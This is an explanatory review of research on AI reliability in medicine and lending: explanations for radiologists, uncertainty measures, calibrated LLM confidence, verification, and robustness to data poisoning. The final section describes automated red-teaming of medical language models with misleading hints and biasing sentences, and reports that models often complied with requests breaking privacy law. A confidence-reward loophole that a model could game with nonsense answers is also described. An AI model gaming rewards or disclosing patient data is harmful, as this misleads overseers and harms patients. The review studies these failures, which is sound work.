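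Part of that advantage comes from better advice. GPT-4 got one more case out of 20 right when asked to reason step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis, and one case is worth up to 5 points of a radiologist's score. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference and still found a benefit from the reasoning. But the benefit was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. They point out that this check leaves out the cases where advice made the most difference.

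MCML's *Medical Diagnoses* (2026) mentions neither check. It reports that step-by-step explanations made doctors more likely to recognise errors, but this is true only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw step-by-step explanations. MCML also reports Feuerriegel's view that the results apply well beyond radiology, but the paper calls the experiment a proof of concept and leaves other specialties to future research.

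GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. When a model is better than its users, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their accuracy, even if they don't understand the model. Research on skin diagnosis by Xuhai Xu and colleagues, from outside MCML, suggests that this happens. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that every type of explanation made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. DHInsights (2026), apparently reporting on the same research, concludes that explanations may sometimes do more harm than good.

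The radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, so they weren't simply deferring to the model. They could compare each step with the image. This helped them check the diagnosis, but it didn't show them how the model worked, because a language model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer, as Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge.

### When an explanation is not enough

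Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations do not give people who have been refused a loan sufficient grounds to overturn the decision. Of the three, only Timo Freiesleben lists MCML as an affiliation.

Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chances. The applicant finds this absurd and concludes that the model is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the applicant's intuition is correct, the conflict shows only that the model errs somewhere among similar cases. Its decision on this applicant could still be right, and since most models make errors somewhere, the lender has little reason to change it.

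They propose three better kinds of evidence. The applicant can show that the lender used wrong data, or present new facts that the model ignored, such as a signed contract for a better job. The applicant can also ask what other, equally good models would have decided.

The last of these is weaker evidence than it seems. If 70 of 100 equally good models reject an applicant and 30 approve, then at least 30% of the models are wrong, whichever answer is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a general version of this. But the disagreement doesn't show that the rejection was wrong, and a lender could reasonably side with the 70. The evidence becomes persuasive only if most of the other models would have approved the loan. Even when all the models agree, they can all be wrong, because they learned from the same data.

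Wrong data is a much stronger ground, and explanations may be more useful there than the paper's title suggests. A lender may hold dozens of facts about an applicant, and Shapley values could show which ones affected the decision enough to be worth checking. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to enter different values and see how the decision changes. Some explanation methods already do something very similar automatically.

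Their main claim survives these objections. They did not analyse Shapley interactions but expect the same result, and the example with A and B supports that expectation. The model's estimate of 60% is the sum of the initial 10%, the 20 points that A adds on its own, the 10 that B adds on its own and the 20 from their interaction. These numbers would still add up to 60% if the patient's real risk were 15%.

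Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that Europeans may already have a right to all three kinds of evidence. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and express their point of view, which supports a right to submit new facts. The case for a right to know what other models would have decided is weaker, because the regulation never mentions other models and a lender would have to train many of them to comply.

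## Can the MCML's methods show when a model will fail?

The MCML's methods can only partly show when a model will fail. Its members can often estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, and for small networks they can prove that certain changes to the input won't alter the output. The evidence is weakest for large language models, which many people now use to ask health questions.

With a dependable warning, the doctors in the radiology experiment might have known which of GPT-4's diagnoses to check again.

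### Chance and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome partly depends on chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has learned too little (epistemic uncertainty). If a scan is too blurry to settle a diagnosis, more training won't help, so the hospital needs another scan. If the training data included no patients with the disease, more data would help, and until then a doctor should decide.

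The usual way to separate the two is to train several models and compare their predictions. The calculation uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when p is 50%. Total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

H(Y) = H(Y | Θ) + I(Y, Θ)

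Y is the outcome, and Θ stands for its unknown true probabilities. Each model's prediction is one possible value of Θ. The total uncertainty, H(Y), is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The aleatoric part, H(Y | Θ), is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The rest, I(Y, Θ), is the epistemic part, which grows as the models disagree more.

Suppose one model gives a 90% probability of pneumonia and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both models give 50%, the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

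### How the split can mislead

That last result may be wrong. Both models might give 50% because thousands of similar patients split evenly, or because neither has learned anything about such patients. The formula gives the same value in either case.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) set out this objection in detail in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They come from the groups of Bernd Bischl and Eyke Hüllermeier, who both co-wrote the paper. They accept the mathematics but doubt that it measures ignorance.

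One of their examples is a learner that has seen no data and treats every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. All of its uncertainty should be epistemic, but the formula classifies 0.72 bits as aleatoric and 0.28 as epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the learner puts half its belief on 0% and half on 100%, even though it is then far from ignorant, having ruled out everything in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the formula measures disagreement more than lack of knowledge.

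They also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are measured on the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even when the outcome depends on chance.

They found similar problems in their experiments. The amount of chance in a set of images is fixed, so the aleatoric estimate should approach a constant from below as the training data grows. In three of four cases, it started high and fell. When they shrank images to 3×3 pixels, accuracy collapsed but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low. This result is less damaging, because no amount of training can recover detail missing from the image.

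A hospital that sends only cases with high epistemic uncertainty to a doctor could therefore miss some of the cases its model handles worst, so it is safer to choose cases by total uncertainty.

### What probly offers

Paul Hofman, Yusuf Sale and Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the critique, later worked on the uncertainty package probly. It lets users replace the entropy split with measures based on variance or distance, or change how they represent uncertainty, but it doesn't settle which measure is right.

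One alternative is a credal set, which keeps a set of possible probabilities instead of averaging them. For the two models that disagree about pneumonia, the set could run from 10% to 90%. Complete ignorance, a range from 0% to 100%, no longer looks the same as a known even chance, which is exactly 50%.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) also compared around 20 methods, with mixed results for the more elaborate ones. In one test, models could decline to classify some photos, ideally the ones they would get wrong, and a single ordinary network did nearly as well as the best methods. In the other, which involved recognising photos unlike anything in the training data, groups of networks were clearly better. Two "evidential" methods, which train one network to report its own lack of knowledge, were among the worst in both tests. One of them, PostNet, came from the group of Stephan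 Günnemann, an MCML PI.

Another test compared ways of choosing which examples to pay experts to label. On two tabular datasets, total uncertainty consistently worked better than epistemic uncertainty. In theory, epistemic uncertainty is ideal for this task, because labels should help most where the model has learned least. Most methods didn't beat an ordinary model trained on randomly chosen examples.

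The package also includes conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels, such as "dog or fox", and guarantees that, say, 90% of these sets contain the right one. This guarantee holds only on average across all cases. Hofman and colleagues checked individual cases, using data for which several people had labelled each item. On one dataset, micebone, four versions of the method all reached about 90% on average but met the 90% target for only 74% to 79% of individual items. The method could easily miss the target for a patient with an unusual condition.

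### Training a language model to state its confidence

Language models can state their confidence as a number when asked, but the number is usually too high. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to correct this. This method scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, another leading machine learning conference.

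The model answers a factual question and then states a confidence from 0 to 10, which the software converts into a probability p. The reward is:

- log(p) if the answer is right
- log(1 − p) if the answer is wrong

If a model is right 70% of the time on a certain type of question, stating 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.7 × log(0.7) + 0.3 × log(0.3) = −0.61, using natural logarithms. Stating 90% gives −0.76, because the three wrong answers in ten are penalised so heavily, and stating 50% gives −0.69. For any true accuracy, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals that accuracy. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

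Many rewards that look fair don't encourage a model to state its confidence accurately. Suppose a model that is right 70% of the time states a confidence of p, and receives p for a right answer and 1 − p for a wrong one. It would average 0.58 by stating 70% but 0.70 by stating 100%, so training on this reward would teach it to overstate its confidence.

The logarithmic reward also has a loophole. A wrong answer with zero confidence gets the same reward as a right answer with full confidence, so a model could score perfectly by giving nonsense answers with zero confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues closed the loophole by holding each answer fixed and training only the confidence. They also capped the most extreme values, since the logarithm of zero is infinite.

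The table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, trained only on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Questions | Calibration error, before and after | Ranking score, before and after |
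|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

The result on TriviaQA is excellent, and accuracy stayed at 63%. The other two rows matter more in practice, because users ask questions that differ from the training data. On medical questions, the model's confidence was still off by 11 percentage points on average, and it gave a wrong answer higher confidence than a right one about a third of the time. MCML's *Teaching Language Models to Express Uncertainty* (2026) reports as its key finding that confidence matches accuracy better "including on tasks outside its training data", but calibration error improved on only one of the two outside tasks.

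A simpler method, the trained probe, also did well. A probe is a small separate program that reads a model's internal values and estimates whether the model's answer is right. On TriviaQA, its calibration error was slightly lower than the reinforcement learning method's (0.019 against 0.023), and it was also lower on all four other language models that Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested. But the probe adapted worse to new questions, with an error of 0.21 on the medical exams and 0.48 on everyday reasoning. The reinforcement learning method therefore looks like the better choice where questions vary a lot.

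The five models had between three and nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. Each training run took a week on a single graphics processor, so other university groups could repeat the experiment. The method works only on questions whose answers software can check, which excludes much of what people ask a chatbot.

### Proving that an output won't change

Confidence figures describe how often a model is wrong across many cases, whereas a robustness guarantee is a proof that, in a single case, no change of a given kind and size can alter the model's decision.

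Suppose a simple model computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. At the point (1, 0.5), the score is 1.5. If each input can move by up to r, the worst case lowers x₁ by r and raises x₂ by r, which reduces the score by 3r. The score therefore stays positive as long as each input moves by less than 0.5. This result covers infinitely many inputs, which can't all be tested individually.

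Neural networks are much harder because they contain many steps that are not simple sums. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, handle them by computing with whole sets of inputs at once:

1. The software represents all the allowed inputs as one geometric shape, called a zonotope. A box is a simple example.
2. It passes the shape through the network layer by layer. Where the exact result would be too complicated, it enlarges the shape slightly so that it still contains every possible output.
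3. If the final shape contains no unsafe output, the proof is complete.
4. If it does contain one, the software picks a suspicious input and runs the network on it. A real failure settles the question.
5. Otherwise, the software discards the inputs that it has already proved safe, splits up the others and starts again.

The new idea is to discard the inputs already shown to be safe. If each input in the simple model can move by up to 0.6, the score can fall to −0.3, but only if x₁ is below 0.55 and x₂ is above 0.8. Once the software has drawn the exact boundary of that corner, it contains less than 2% of the allowed inputs, and all the others are safe. In a neural network, the corner may also prove safe on a second pass, because the method has to enlarge a smaller starting shape less.

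The method cut the average number of subproblems by about 60% on a standard test with collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. It settled 185 of the 186 cases, proving 138 and finding real failures in 47. On a test with sentence classifiers, discarding raised the share of settled cases from 81% to 89%. The strongest rival, α,β-CROWN, had already settled every case in both tests at the 2024 international verification contest. Koller and colleagues used a laptop with less graphics memory than the contest's servers, which makes their result somewhat more impressive.

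*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison of 13 tools. CORA, the software from Matthias Althoff's group at TUM that contains this method, came sixth. Tobias Ladner was on its team and was also one of the organisers. The organisers ran all the tools themselves, awarding 10 points for a right result and deducting 150 for a wrong one. CORA's rank is partly due to its narrower coverage, since it entered 17 of the 24 regular benchmarks and the top three tools entered all of them.

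Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Fast verification software is evidently getting easier to write, so new mathematical ideas may become the more valuable contribution from groups like Althoff's. Althoff's papers appear in MCML's publication lists, although *Out of the Shadows* lists only TUM as an affiliation.

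Size is the main obstacle. In the worst case, the number of subproblems grows exponentially. The Llama model in the confidence experiments is roughly 600,000 times as large as the collision-avoidance networks, which have about 13,000 parameters. The contest had benchmarks for an image network with 138 million parameters and for transformers, the design behind today's language models, but CORA entered neither. The transformers had only two or three layers, and the proofs covered changes of at most 1/255 to each input value.

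Even a complete proof shows only that the decision stays the same under changes that someone specified in advance. If the original diagnosis was wrong, the model will make the same mistake on every similar image the proof covers. A new scanner may also alter an image in ways that no simple limit on each pixel describes, and a proof based on such a limit would not cover those changes.

Günnemann's group studies changes to the training data. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, gave the first guarantees of robustness to such changes for neural networks that process graphs, such as papers linked by citations. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) extends the approach to training labels that an attacker has flipped. Its exact method can handle graphs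 only up to about the size of Cora-ML and Citeseer, citation graphs with a few thousand papers each.

### Medical language models under pressure

Researchers have no proofs for large language models, so they have to search for failures. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) automated that search in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. Daniel Rückert, an MCML director, was one of the senior authors, and *Nature Health* published the study in July 2026.

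They tested 15 language models, plus a sixteenth on exam questions. The median score on the unmodified exam questions was 86%. They then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and had a second AI system alter them over up to five rounds. It could reverse the question, add answer options, or insert an irrelevant story, a misleading hint or a physically impossible measurement. It chose its next change based on the model's earlier replies.

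| Test | What the model faced | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Up to five rounds of changes | 94% |
| Open-ended health questions, six best models | Stories, hints and impossible values | 76% |
| Privacy | A direct request that would break privacy law | 86% |
| Privacy | The same request, with an instruction to obey the law | 67% |
| Bias | One added sentence that suggests a biased conclusion | 81% |
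| Bias | A different patient identity, language or emotional tone | about 24% each |
| False medical statements | Difficult questions without changes | 63% for commercial models, 73% for open ones |

The 94% failure rate includes every question that the model got wrong in any of up to five rounds. An independent 43% chance of error in each round would be enough to reach 94% after five rounds. The rate for ordinary patients, who aren't trying to cause mistakes, is probably much lower. The results also include no comparison with doctors under the same pressure. But reversing the question to ask which treatment is not suitable was enough to cause an error 60% of the time on average, and a competent doctor should be able to answer that.

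OpenAI's o4-mini was the most robust model on exam questions but still failed on 69% of them. The larger o3 had the best initial score on open-ended questions but was no more robust than the other leading models. A hospital therefore can't use an ordinary test score to choose the most robust model.

The privacy result is more worrying because the first test did not try to trick the models. They usually complied with requests that would break American or European privacy law, and an explicit instruction to obey the law prevented only some of the failures. These scenarios cover information that comes up in a conversation, not whether someone can extract a patient's record from a model's training data.

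MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), written for a general audience, makes some of the study's findings sound simpler than they are. On bias, it mentions a patient's background, income and tone of voice, which each changed about a quarter of the recommendations. It leaves out the suggestive sentence, which had by far the largest effect. Some of the smaller effects may be ordinary variation, since a language model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

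The article says that the models made things up "without any prodding at all", but Pan and colleagues chose the 131 questions from a collection designed to expose errors, keeping only those that the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had always failed. The paper's summary puts the rate of false statements above 74%, while the averages for the nine commercial and six open models imply about 67% overall. The automatic checker was right on 82% of test cases, and the reported rates include a correction for its errors.

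All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages probably don't describe the systems that patients use now. The method should stay useful longer because it creates new questions on every run, though Pan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train their models against its tricks. Gu (2025) tested health models that also interpret images, using missing or misleading inputs and changed formats, and found similar weaknesses. This makes it less likely that the problem comes from one team's choice of tricks.
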